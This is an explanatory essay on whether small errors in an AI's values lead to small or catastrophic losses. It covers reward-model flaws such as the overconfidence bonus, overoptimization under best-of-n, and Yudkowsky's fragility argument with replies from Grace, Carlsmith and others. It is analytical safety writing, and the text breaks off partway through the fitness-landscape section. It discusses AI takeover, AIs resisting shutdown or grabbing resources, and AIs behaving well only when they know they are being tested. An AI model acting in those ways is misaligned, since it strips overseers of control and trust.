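# Do small errors in an AI's values cause small or catastrophic losses?

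## What the question means and how an error in values reaches an outcome

An AI system that chooses between actions needs a standard for telling better results from worse. Developers may provide a formula that awards points, a neural network trained on people's judgments, or a written set of principles. All of these are *value specifications*, and so are the values a system ends up with after training, whether or not anyone intended them. A specification stands in for the *true reward*, the function that would score every outcome exactly as the people concerned would. Nobody has managed to write that function down. In practice, the system optimizes a *proxy reward*, which is always somewhat wrong.

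Small errors in an AI's values might worsen the outcome gradually, so that a slightly wrong specification gives a slightly disappointing result, or some small errors might ruin the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 claim that human value is fragile is a version of the second view, and much of the worry about advanced AI depends on it.

The developers of an assistant that answers health questions might grade its answers with a neural network that is mostly accurate but slightly overrates answers that sound confident. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) expresses this kind of flaw as a formula that adds a bonus to the main reward when an answer uses words from a short list that includes "certainly", "definitely" and "no doubt". The bonus is capped at 0.5. Whether such a flaw causes small or catastrophic losses depends on what happens between the grading and an answer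 reaching the user.

### From human judgments to an outcome

Most chat assistants learn what people want partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human judgments about which of two answers is better and use them to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answer people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. After a model's initial training on text, developers now combine RLHF with other methods, including ones that reward answers a computer can check, but RLHF is still the main method where quality is a matter of taste or judgment.

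The reward model reads a question and an answer and returns a single number. The usual recipe, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns two such numbers into a prediction:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the model predicts that 73 percent of judges will prefer A. If A leads by three points, the model predicts 95 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

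People's judgments may already be skewed before a reward model is fitted to them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with a strengthener ("I'm certain that") 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. In the human comparisons behind such models, annotators marked down hedging but showed no particular preference for strengtheners. The fitting adds errors of its own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models on answers altered to contain features such as jargon or vagueness, and compared how often the models and human judges preferred the altered version. The rates differed systematically, with a gap of about 15 percent even for heavily structured answers, where the match was closest.

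Next comes optimization. A language model's *policy* is its rule of behavior: for each question, a probability for every possible answer. In reinforcement learning the model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. To stop the model drifting too far, developers usually subtract a penalty based on *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

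KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P is the new policy and Q is the one it started from. The sum is zero when the two policies are identical. It becomes large when the new policy often gives answers that the old one almost never gave.

*Best-of-n sampling* is a simpler way to optimize that leaves the model unchanged. The system draws n answers to the same question, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. If no two answers tie, the returned answer's position in the ranking of all possible answers has density n·u^(n−1), where u runs from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest), and the KL divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n. This is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically produces a much larger divergence.

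The last link is the outcome, measured by the true reward. Suppose the assistant can give a careful, hedged answer with a true reward of 0.9 or a breezy, confident one with a true reward of 0.7, and the reward model adds 0.3 for confidence. The proxy scores are then 0.9 and 1.0, so the breezy answer scores higher. The *regret* is the true reward lost by following the proxy's best policy instead of the truly best one, which here is 0.2.

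Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found something close to this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took two copies of the same answer and attached a confidence rating of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. Reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer. The team also compared language models' stated confidence on common-sense questions before and after RLHF, and found that it went from being spread across the scale to being concentrated at the top. But the same training generally made the models more accurate, so the flawed proxy still carried a lot of good information. Users got an assistant that was right more often, but whose stated confidence was a worse guide to when it was wrong.

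That case covers only one kind of error and a modest amount of optimization. The general question has no answer until someone states how to measure the distance between two specifications, how strong the optimization is, and what counts as catastrophic. Many apparent disagreements about fragile values arise because people make different assumptions about these three things.

### How far apart are two specifications?

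*Worst-case error* is the largest gap between proxy and true reward over all possible situations. *Average error* is the gap averaged over some sampled set of situations. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, average the squared gap between the reward model and the true reward over the answers that the starting model tends to give. Standard training reduces this average because the human comparisons come from such answers. Nobody can check the worst case for a language model because there are far too many possible answers.

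The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and a reward model is exactly right except about one kind of worthless answer, which it scores 1 instead of 0. Suppose also that the starting model gives that kind of answer once in a million tries, and that every other answer scores below 1. The average squared error is then one millionth, but the worst-case error is 1, the largest possible.

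A third measure counts edits to the description. The standard example is the sign flip, where a minus sign in front of the reward makes the system rank every pair of outcomes in reverse. OpenAI once did this by accident while training a language model. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research essay, describes the flip as essentially a one-bit change that yields the worst possible optimized outcome. Although the edit is tiny, if rewards range from −1 to 1 and there are outcomes at both ends, the worst-case error is 2, the largest possible. The average error could be almost any size within that range. It is small if nearly all the sampled outcomes are worth about zero, because flipping the sign barely changes those values.

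The claim that a tiny change can ruin everything is trivially true if "tiny" means that few symbols change. That tells us little about reward models, whose errors come from limited and skewed human judgments, not usually from typing mistakes. The same essay points out that small changes usually have small effects. For example, if the loss is a bowl-shaped function over ordinary space, nudging its parameters moves the bottom of the bowl only a little. For learned specifications, average error matters most in practice because it is the measure developers can estimate. It is also the less reassuring of the two measures, since a low average leaves room for large errors in rare cases.

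The measured size of an error also depends on the units. A reward model's scores have no natural zero, and rescaling the true reward would not change the preferences it represents. A gap of 0.3 between the two is therefore meaningful only if both are on a common scale.

### How hard the system optimizes

The reward model described earlier misjudges one answer in a million. Under best-of-n with n = 1,000, the bad answer appears among the candidates for about one question in a thousand. With the same reward model and n = 10 million, it appears for nearly every question, and best-of-n selects it whenever it appears.

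Real reward models show a milder version of this. Huang and colleagues used one to pick answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose with n at first, then fell even though the reward model's scores stayed high. This decline is called *overoptimization*, in which the true reward falls as the proxy reward rises. Choosing n well helps a good deal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a well-tuned n is optimal if the goal is to win comparisons against other answers, though the method can still exploit the reward model's errors.

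*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) represents the strength of optimization with a parameter, k. At k = 0, the world keeps its initial probabilities. As k grows, probability moves toward the states that the agent values most. The paper's example is a railroad junction with two trains and two switches, where the agent's values match the humans' in three of four states.

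| State of the switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

One of their optimizers multiplies each state's initial probability by e^(k × agent's value) and rescales the results to sum to one, so a larger k means a stronger optimizer. If all states start out equally likely, the expected human value is 0.50 at k = 0 and 0.49 at k = 1, so a weak optimizer with these values does about as well as chance. The expected value falls to 0.26 at k = 10 and below 0.01 at k = 50, because a strong optimizer crashes the trains.

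The example is contrived. An error in one state out of four is not small, and this one falls on the worst state. But one point applies more generally: serious damage takes skill, so a flawed objective is dangerous to the extent that something skilled is pursuing it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the same point about a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If the agent acted at random, it would struggle to get a change accepted into the code, let alone black out a city.

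### What counts as a catastrophe

Reinforcement learning theory usually measures loss by regret, the gap between the best possible result and the one the system achieves. Large regret is not enough to show a catastrophe, because a system can fall well short of the best possible result and still leave everyone better off than before. A theorem showing that a wrong specification causes large regret may therefore describe a missed gain rather than harm.

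At the other end, Cross and colleagues call a value function catastrophic, without qualification, if optimizing it drives the true value down to that of the worst possible state. They also have a graded version, in which the true value falls below a chosen level. The unqualified definition is too strict for a general test. To reach the worst possible state, an agent would have to behave as if it hated us, and hardly anyone's main fear is a malicious machine. The common fear is that a system will pursue something else and wreck what people care about along the way, much as people clear a rainforest without meaning to harm the animals.

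In November 2026 Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, proposed two reference points in between. *Baseline value* is the true reward, added up over time, if nobody deploys the agent and life carries on. Anything below it is a net harm. But a robot that knocks over a vase also lands below baseline, so the definition needs a sense of degree. *Orthogonal value* supplies the scale. It is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences: formally, one that is statistically independent of the true reward and otherwise has the simplest distribution, the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance V is then *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

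V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

At η = 0, the outcome is no better than it would have been without the agent. At η = 1, the agent has destroyed everything that made the world suit people better than an arbitrary arrangement of matter would.

They work this out on a toy grid of 48 by 48 squares, with one square that people want to be near and one that they want to avoid. Past human effort has put the starting point near the good square, and people would keep moving toward it without an agent. The baseline value is about 7.8, with 4.1 from the good starting point and 3.7 from the expected further progress. The orthogonal value is exactly 0, and all results on this grid lie between −10 and 10. An agent that achieves 8 may have a regret of almost 2, but it has still improved slightly on the baseline. An agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half of what people had or could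 expect. One that achieves 0 has undone all of it, yet a test based on the worst case would put it only about halfway down the scale.

Few people would care about losing a position on a grid, so Marklund and colleagues also use an example from the building game Minecraft. An agent arrives to help a player who has spent a long time building a city. Filling the game world with random blocks would destroy the city, and the player would surely call that a catastrophe. The loss would be enormous but still far from the worst possible. If the player is terrified of spiders, a city of giant spider-shaped buildings would be worse, and a random world is very unlikely to contain one.

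In the definition, "simplest" depends on the programming language, and the authors rule out odd languages by judgment, not by proof. The definition averages in advance over everything the designers are unsure about, so it evaluates a way of building agents rather than a single accident. It makes sense only where baseline value exceeds orthogonal value, which should hold on Earth but need not hold in every model. It replaces a definition from their March 2026 paper on consequentialist objectives, which set the lower reference point at what a highly capable agent would achieve by optimizing an unrelated goal. They dropped that version because it built in the contested assumption that such an agent does terrible damage.

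On this scale, the overconfident health assistant is probably not a catastrophe of any degree. If people are better informed with it than without it, its performance is above baseline and the flaw causes only regret. If enough people trust its wrong answers, its performance could fall below baseline, but a confident tone is far from enough to undo a large share of what medicine has achieved.

### Steepness and ruggedness

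"Fragile" can mean that each unit of error destroys a lot of value, or that the loss varies unpredictably from one small error to the next. Suppose that a single edit to a specification destroys 10 percent of the value on average. In a *steep* world, every edit destroys 10 percent, so a developer who halves the number of errors can expect to roughly halve the loss. In a *rugged* world, one edit in ten destroys all the value and the rest do no harm. A developer who tries five random edits there has a 59 percent chance of seeing no harm and concluding that the specification is robust.

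Biologists have had to pull these apart in their study of *fitness landscapes*, which map each genotype to its reproductive success. One natural way to measure roughness is to compare each genotype with its neighbors one mutation away. Lobkovsky, Wolf and Koonin (2011), in *Predictability of Evolutionary Trajectories in Fitness Landscapes*, warn that this mixes up roughness and steepness, because even a perfectly smooth slope has differences between neighbors. A model called Rough Mount Fuji, which Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, review, keeps them separate:

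fitness = −c × (number of mutations away from a reference genotype) + a random term with spread σ

Here c is the steepness, and the ratio σ/c gives the ruggedness. Researchers can fit measured data with a straight-line model in which every mutation has a fixed effect. *Deconstructing empirical fitness seascapes across scales of granularity* divides the error left over from this fit, which it uses as the roughness, by the average size of the mutations' effects, which it uses as the slope.

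The same picture works for specifications. Each point is a specification, and its height is the true reward that results when a system optimizes it. The shape then depends on how strong the optimizer is. At the railroad junction with k = 0, every specification gives an expected human value of 0.50, so the landscape is flat. At k = 1, raising the agent's value for the crash from 0.85 to 0.95 lowers the expected human value from 0.51 to 0.49. In the limit of unlimited optimization, only the agent's top-ranked state matters. Raising the agent's value for the crash from 0 to 0.85 then has no effect on the outcome, but raising it further to 0.95 lowers the human value from 0.9 to 0.

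## Arguments that human values are fragile, and the replies

It is easy to design a railroad junction where misjudging one state ruins everything, but harder to tell whether human values have the same weakness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued in a 2009 essay that they do. People still disagree about how much he showed, partly because he made a modest claim in that essay and a much stronger one elsewhere.

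### Yudkowsky's argument

The essay's conclusion is that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless a goal system that inherits human morals in detail is steering it. Yudkowsky wasn't asking for a future that looks human. He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures we could never understand, and he counted our standards for improving our morals among the things to pass on. The essay leans on a long series of earlier posts, but the reasoning comes down to five premises:

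1. Valuable things come into existence because something that values them acts to create them.
2. Human values have many parts, which come from the accidents of our evolution. Natural selection took behavior that once helped people reproduce and made them want it for its own sake.
3. Other minds need not share these parts. A machine that wants only paperclips won't decide that paperclips are a poor goal, because it would judge any change of goal by the number of paperclips that result.
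4. Some parts are indispensable. If a mind has all the others but lacks one of these, the future it likes best is close to worthless to us.
5. Whatever goals end up in control will steer the future hard, and nobody will be able to correct them.

Yudkowsky supports the fourth premise with examples. One is a mind that shares nearly all human values but lacks our dislike of repetition. It would work out the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind values the feelings of making a discovery, finding love and helping a friend, but doesn't care whether any of these things happen. It would produce the feelings directly, like the "experience machine" that philosophers use to ask whether pleasure is all that matters. Conversely, a third cares about real discoveries but not about conscious experience, so it would fill the universe with achievements that nobody is there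 to enjoy. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether this last agent is possible.

One objection is that any intelligent mind would need something like boredom to learn. Yudkowsky answers that a mind with a fixed goal explores only while exploring helps it reach that goal, then repeats the best option it has found. People want novelty even after that point. Some critics reply that competition would preserve the taste for novelty, since a mind that stopped learning would lose to its rivals as the world changed. That may be true in a world with many rivals, but the argument doesn't apply to a system that has none. Even among rivals, competition would preserve only the kinds of curiosity that help a mind compete.

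Thought experiments like these can show that some small errors in values would be ruinous. One convincing case is enough, and formal proofs now show the same thing. But thought experiments can't show how common such errors are, because the author chooses which errors to consider. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay is consistent with this limit, since he wrote that more than one "single blow" would destroy all value, but that not every blow would.

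Yudkowsky has made stronger claims elsewhere. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value created by an AI that followed it would fall off rapidly. Yudkowsky has also compared a goal system that is 90 percent right to dialing nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly, which does not reach someone who is 90 percent similar to him. Both claims are about typical errors, and the three cases don't support them.

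Yudkowsky's phone number analogy is a poor guide to the effects of small errors in values. A ten-digit number has 90 neighbors that differ in one digit, and all of them reach somebody else because phone companies don't give similar numbers to similar people. The analogy therefore assumes what Yudkowsky would have to prove, that small changes in values greatly change how good the outcome is.

There are 8,000 ways to change one bit of the 1,000-byte specification, and how much value each change loses depends on how the specification is encoded. One wrong bit changes a single dot in an uncompressed image file, but it can garble everything that follows in a compressed file. An exact definition of happiness squeezed into as few bytes as possible would probably behave like the compressed file. A large neural network usually tolerates small errors better. Developers routinely round off its parameters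 to save memory, with little effect on its behavior.

### Learned values make different mistakes

In 2019 Katja Grace, who researches the long-term effects of AI, pointed out that each of Yudkowsky's cases leaves something out entirely. She compared forgetting consciousness when describing a good future to forgetting nostrils when describing a face. A network that learns from photographs doesn't need a handwritten description, and although the faces it produces are slightly off in many small ways, most still look very much like faces. Grace expected the errors in a learned model of human flourishing to be similarly harmless. She thought even a handwritten description might be quite close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years, instead of one writer spending an hour on how it might fail.

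Carlsmith agrees that the cases involve a rather special kind of slight difference. He also notes that plenty of people, including some of his friends, would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with experience machines. These people wouldn't consider the futures in the examples ruined. Many readers find Yudkowsky's verdicts plausible, but the verdicts aren't neutral measurements of the true reward.

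Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) argues against learning values from examples. It considers an AI that learns what a smile is from labeled photographs. A huge number of different concepts fit the same labels. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 dots, a number with 19,729 digits, and a million labeled photographs classify only a million of them. An AI that set out to maximize "smiles" might therefore fill space with microscopic smiley faces, because nothing in its training had ruled them out.

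If this argument rests only on counting the concepts that fit the training data, it also implies that image classifiers should fail on new photographs. In fact, they label new photographs well, because training strongly favors some of those concepts over others. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), objects that pessimists often rely on this general worry without explaining why networks generalize as well as they do. The smiley-face example suggests a better argument, though, because the AI in it maximizes its objective.

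### Typical faces and top-scoring faces

A face generator draws *typical* examples. It has learned roughly how likely different images are, and it produces one of the likely ones. An AI that optimizes a learned value specification looks for the outcome with the *highest score*, which is a different task. To see the difference, take a classifier that gives each image x a score s(x) for how much it resembles a face, and search for a better image by changing the dots a little at a time:

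new x = old x + η × ∇s(x)

Here ∇s(x) is the gradient, the change to the dots that raises the score fastest, and η is the step size. After many steps, the search often reaches an image that looks like noise to a person but that the classifier rates as almost certainly a face. This can happen even if the classifier is right about nearly every photograph anyone would take. The reward model that misjudges one answer in a million is vulnerable to the same kind of search.

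Carlsmith illustrates this contrast with cats. Recognizing an unfamiliar cat takes a less exact concept of "cat" than creating the most catlike image possible, because only the second task involves searching for the concept's flaws. He isn't sure how to test this. An image generator asked for the maximally catlike picture returns reasonable cats, but he leans toward gradient search for the most catlike image as the fairer test, because people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them either. Nobody knows what an equally thorough search of a human brain would find, and the result might not look very human.

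The general version of this reply is called *extremal Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In Carlsmith's rough sketch, the proxy and the true reward are correlated among familiar outcomes, but a strong optimizer searches a much larger space where they are not. A top proxy score there is no evidence of a high true reward, so the best guess about the chosen outcome's true reward is the average over that space. That average is close to zero, because a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to us. In Marklund and colleagues' terms, the optimizer ends up near orthogonal value, which is a catastrophe of the highest degree.

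The weak step in the argument is the claim that the proxy stops correlating with the true reward. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight and that its defenders need to give a much fuller account of when and why this happens. A proxy that stays close to the true reward everywhere, even in unusual cases, is safe to maximize. Grace's analogy therefore fails if the generated faces are her only evidence, because they are typical examples. But the reply to her shows only that good typical examples can't rule out a learned value specification going badly wrong in unusual cases, not that it will.

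### Are people's values fragile to each other?

Carlsmith points out that the extremal Goodhart argument would apply equally to two people whose values differ slightly. Classical utilitarians want the most happiness and the least suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday choices, but at the extreme, classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians would settle for an empty one. Even two people who both want bliss might define it a little differently, and each might see the other's perfect universe as a waste. If the argument applies to any difference in values, however small, then a person can't trust their own future self after a book slightly changes their values.

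Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts that conclusion. Its absurdity is a reason to look for a missing condition in the argument. One candidate is the size of the difference, since AIs may differ from people far more than people differ from each other. This answer is sensible, but accepting it means giving up the claim that *any* slight error is fatal. How large an error has to be to be fatal is then an empirical question.

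Another reply is that people would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith separates this from fragility, which is about whether strong optimization of slightly different values leads to very different worlds. People who start out with slightly different values might all converge, after ideal reflection, on a single set of values that is extremely fragile. They could then trust each other, but not a machine whose values were slightly wrong. Or they might never agree, yet be fairly happy with each other's ideal worlds. Carlsmith calls convergence between people a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended.

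Some values aren't fragile. Someone who mainly wants there to be no suffering would accept a universe of paperclips or rocks. A goal of making at least one paperclip leaves nearly everything else untouched. And an AI that cares a little about how things go by our standards might leave us well off while giving up little, if our needs take few resources to meet. Carlsmith lists such "nice" values as an exception to fragility, though he worries that the right sort of niceness may itself be a narrow target under strong optimization.

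A related worry applies even if machines never take over. In Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a view close to his own. On this view, humanity has a better than 80 percent chance of surviving this century, but if it does, we should expect the future to be less than 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. That would be an enormous loss but not necessarily a catastrophe, because a tenth of the best feasible future could still be far better than the present.

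### Fragile to which errors, and in what kind of world?

Grace also objected to the assumption that an AI would suddenly take control and keep its first set of values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can keep modifying them, and the outcome depends on whether people correct them faster than their influence grows. She noted that the world already has many imperfectly aligned forces, such as corporations and political competition, and that laws and social pressure push back against them. It isn't obvious that somewhat misaligned AI would be worse than these forces.

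As an example of this race, suppose AI systems control 1 percent of important decisions today and their share doubles every year, reaching 100 percent in about seven years. If people halve the error in the systems' values each year, less than 1 percent of the original error will remain by then. If they halve it every two years, about 9 percent will remain. Whether 9 percent is tolerable depends on how fragile human values are. Grace guessed that the result might well be a wonderful utopia, though not the best possible one.

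About a year later, the alignment researcher Alex Turner reviewed the exchange and argued that the participants had been debating different propositions. In his view, value fragility is a *sensitivity measure* of how much the desirability of the outcome changes when someone alters the key actors' motivations, given a starting point and the *dynamics*, meaning everything that turns those motivations into an outcome. The debaters had not specified which alterations or which dynamics they meant.

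For example, changing the data an AI learns from differs from changing the finished goal of a perfect maximizer. The AI also behaves differently if it is a *quantilizer* instead of a maximizer, which means it picks at random from, say, the top 1 percent of a set of ordinary actions instead of searching for the best one. Two people can agree about how wrong an AI's values are and still disagree about the result, because one imagines a sudden takeover by a maximizer and the other imagines many limited systems keeping each other in check.

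John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, complained instead that nobody in the debate knew what it should mean for two goals to be "close". Two goals may seem close in human concepts but be far apart in the concepts an AI uses. He and Turner ended up with a test that effectively measures regret over the states of the world the AI can reach.

Wentworth also offered a toy model. Near the best state, the loss from a small displacement is approximately

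loss ≈ ½ (λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …)

where each d is the distance moved in one direction and each λ is how sharply value falls in that direction. A displacement of 0.1 costs 0.5 if λ is 100, but only 0.00005 if λ is 0.01. An error is therefore dangerous if it pushes the world in a direction that people care about a great deal, and almost free otherwise.

Wentworth said this model had a very long list of problems. The most important one here is that the formula holds only near the best state, while the fragility argument is mainly about a maximizer that jumps to a state far from it. Still, the exchange showed that Yudkowsky's and Grace's intuitions could both be correct, each for a different combination of error and optimizer.

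### Language models that can judge outcomes

Grace's guess that machines could learn a decent picture of human values looked much stronger after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. That year, Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* argued that MIRI's researchers should conclude that alignment is easier than they had thought. They used to present two difficulties. The first was specifying a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does, and the second was making an AI pursue what the function recommends. Barnett's evidence includes a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI, who described the scene in the film *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic, and said the first difficulty was that the broom's goal left out other things Mickey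 cares about.

GPT-4 would not flood the room, since it gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett argued that developers would soon be able to ask such a model how good an outcome is and use its answers as the function. In his view, the complexity of human values now shows only that developers must have machines learn those values instead of writing them out by hand.

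Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never expected superintelligent machines to have trouble modeling reality, which includes what people want. A machine can understand a value without pursuing it, a point MIRI summarized in the slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care." Soares recalled predicting, at least a year before GPT-4, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions.

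Barnett had anticipated this reply and said he was not claiming that MIRI expected AIs to misunderstand people. He argued that knowledge inside a machine that might lie or stay silent is much less useful than a judgment that anyone can ask for and build into a training process. He seems right about that. Someone who feared in 2010 that no one could produce a usable description of ordinary human values has less to fear now.

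But this is evidence about how hard values are to describe, not how fragile they are. Good answers to everyday questions show that the average error is low in the kinds of situations people ask about. If a powerful system searched for the outcome that GPT-4 would rate highest, the problem would be the same as in the search for the top-scoring face, and we couldn't predict what it would find from sensible answers about ordinary dilemmas. Barnett and MIRI's researchers also differ on which values a model should match. Barnett means the judgments people make now, while MIRI's researchers often mean what people would want after much more knowledge and reflection. A model can closely match people's current judgments without settling whether it matches what they would want on reflection.

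### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's critical review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, grants their opening point that an AI far more capable than any person, with long-term plans and no particular wish for us to live happily, would wipe us out. Carlsmith reconstructs the fuller argument as the claims that current methods produce AIs with a messy mix of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training, that the world such an AI would most like is basically worthless to people, and that a superintelligent AI could take over and create that world.

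This differs from the 2009 argument. Yudkowsky has said that the book doesn't emphasize the old fragility thesis much, because with today's methods "we're not likely to get that kind of close miss". He expects an AI to pick up rough versions of some human values in training, and then to pursue them outside training, where the outcome that best satisfies them is nothing like what we hoped for. That would be a large error, so the book's argument could succeed even if small errors were harmless, and proof that small errors are ruinous would add little to it.

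The book's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favored people who had many children, and people ended up wanting sex and sweet food. Once they invented contraception and ice cream, these desires no longer matched what selection had favored. Carlsmith replies that evolution could not aim people at reproductive fitness because our ancestors had no such concept. Language models, by contrast, learn human concepts such as honesty from text before developers start to shape their motives, which he argues makes those concepts more likely to end up guiding the models. He also objects to treating every case of strange AI behavior as evidence that alignment is hard while ignoring the many cases of good behavior in new situations. Even so, he thinks it quite plausible that the motives of future AIs will be alien in important ways.

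Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more matter and energy. The arithmetic supports this if the drives are numerous and independent. If each of 50 drives has a 5 percent chance of being impossible to fully satisfy, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of them is. Carlsmith questions whether AIs will have so many separate drives. He also notes that an AI could want more resources without deciding to seize them, because other motives may outweigh the desire, especially if a takeover would be difficult and failure would have serious consequences.

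### Motives about actions

Carlsmith grants, for the sake of argument, that a slightly wrong long-term goal leads to a nearly worthless world if a system optimizes it hard enough. He replies that developers should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to resist shutdown, take over or otherwise "go rogue", rather than AIs whose long-term goals we'd be happy to see optimized without limit. Yudkowsky calls the second kind of AI a *sovereign*, and calls an AI *corrigible* if it has imperfect values but somehow doesn't seize control. MIRI's researchers agree that corrigible AI is the better near-term aim, but doubt that anyone can achieve it with current methods.

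The motive to refuse to go rogue is about actions rather than outcomes. A person with a strict rule against lying doesn't try to minimize the number of lies in the world. They refuse to lie today even if that means they will tell five lies tomorrow. Similarly, an AI with this motive would check whether an action follows its instructions. It wouldn't try to maximize how often it follows instructions over its lifetime, a goal that could give it a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

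Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some odd cases. Carlsmith argues that the second AI may still behave well when it matters. Two honest people also have slightly different ideas of honesty, and we don't expect either to start deceiving others as soon as they face an unusual situation. The AI uses its concept to classify actions as acceptable or unacceptable, which is more like recognizing a cat than generating the most catlike image. Even if it looked for the most "schmonest" action, that action would probably be strange but not especially likely to involve taking over the world. Long-term goals differ in this respect because power helps achieve nearly all of them.

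Carlsmith adds that he has seen no argument that corrigibility is fragile in the way long-term value may be. Such an argument would have to show that slightly different motives, with identical behavior in training, probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power in the real world. He's right that the old thought experiments don't show this, since they are all about outcomes. But the lack of an argument is little reassurance when so much is at stake, and Carlsmith concedes that the plan could fail in several ways.

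The most serious problem is the *nearest unblocked neighbor*. People will want AIs that work hard toward distant results, such as making a company profitable over ten years, and a rule against certain actions gets in the way of that work. Suppose an AI's concept of honesty wrongly approves one dishonest plan in 10,000. An AI that considers a handful of plans will probably never run into the mistake, but one that searches a million dishonest plans for the most profitable will find about a hundred that pass. Even though the AI uses honesty only as a filter, its search for profit puts that filter under optimization pressure. Carlsmith accepts that small errors are bad when a rule has to restrain some other optimization like this. He hopes that a broad motive to follow instructions would do better, because an AI that pursued profit only because of its instructions would pursue it less hard if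 that motive weakened.

The rule also needs the right weight. If it is too weak, the AI will break it for a large enough gain. If it is too strong, the AI will be too cautious about breaking it to be useful, which is why Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are a bad idea. An AI's concepts may also shift as it learns more, so that "lying" no longer covers what it used to. The AI may behave well in tests only because it knows they are tests. One reader objected that ordinary training mostly rewards results, so the AI would still be aiming at outcomes and the rule would have only a superficial effect.

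For these reasons, Carlsmith is optimistic mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, whose opportunities to go rogue can still be restricted. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on machines that are smarter than us, and whose drives we don't understand, to turn down chances to take power. He would use the earlier, weaker systems to help find a way to build AI without relying on such refusals.

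## What biologists have measured about fitness landscapes

Yudkowsky's claim about mutating a 1,000-byte specification is a prediction about typical errors, and nobody has tested it on values. Biologists have run a similar experiment on genes many times. They take a working gene, make thousands of versions with small random changes, and measure how well each version does its job. The results show that in a huge space of possible sequences, some changes can do little harm while others stop the gene from working. They can't settle Yudkowsky's prediction, because a gene is not a statement of what anyone wants.

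### Wright's peaks and valleys

The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932. *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008) recounts that he drew it as a picture because his mentor feared biologists would not follow the mathematics alone. The picture was a contour map on which neighboring points are genotypes that differ by one gene and contour lines show fitness. Natural selection moves a population uphill because fitter variants leave more offspring. At a peak, every available mutation lowers fitness, so selection holds the population there even if much higher peaks lie across a valley.

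Wright thought the central problem of evolution was how a species gets from a low peak to a higher one. He proposed that species split into small local groups, where chance matters more than in a large population. Some groups drift into a valley, and one that happens to reach a higher peak spreads its genes to the others. When Pigliucci wrote, biologists were still arguing about how often this happens.

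Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, doubted that populations would get stuck so easily. On a line, a point is a peak if it is higher than the points on either side. A genotype with 1,000 possible mutations is a peak only if all 1,000 lower its fitness. If even one raises it, selection can move the population higher. Wright knew his map was drastically simplified and estimated that an accurate one would need about 9,000 dimensions. With that many dimensions, there may be many ways around a valley that cuts off a peak on paper.

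### How mutations interact

Whether a landscape has one peak or many depends on how mutations affect each other. Take two sites in a gene, each in its original state (0) or mutated (1), and write f(10) for the fitness when only the first site has mutated. Biologists usually measure fitness on a logarithmic scale, so that the effects of independent mutations add up. Ferretti, Weinreich and colleagues (2015), in *Epistasis and constraints in fitness landscapes*, give the standard measure of the interaction:

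e = f(11) + f(00) − f(10) − f(01)

If e is zero, each mutation has the same effect whether or not the other is present. Otherwise, there is *epistasis*, which comes in three kinds.

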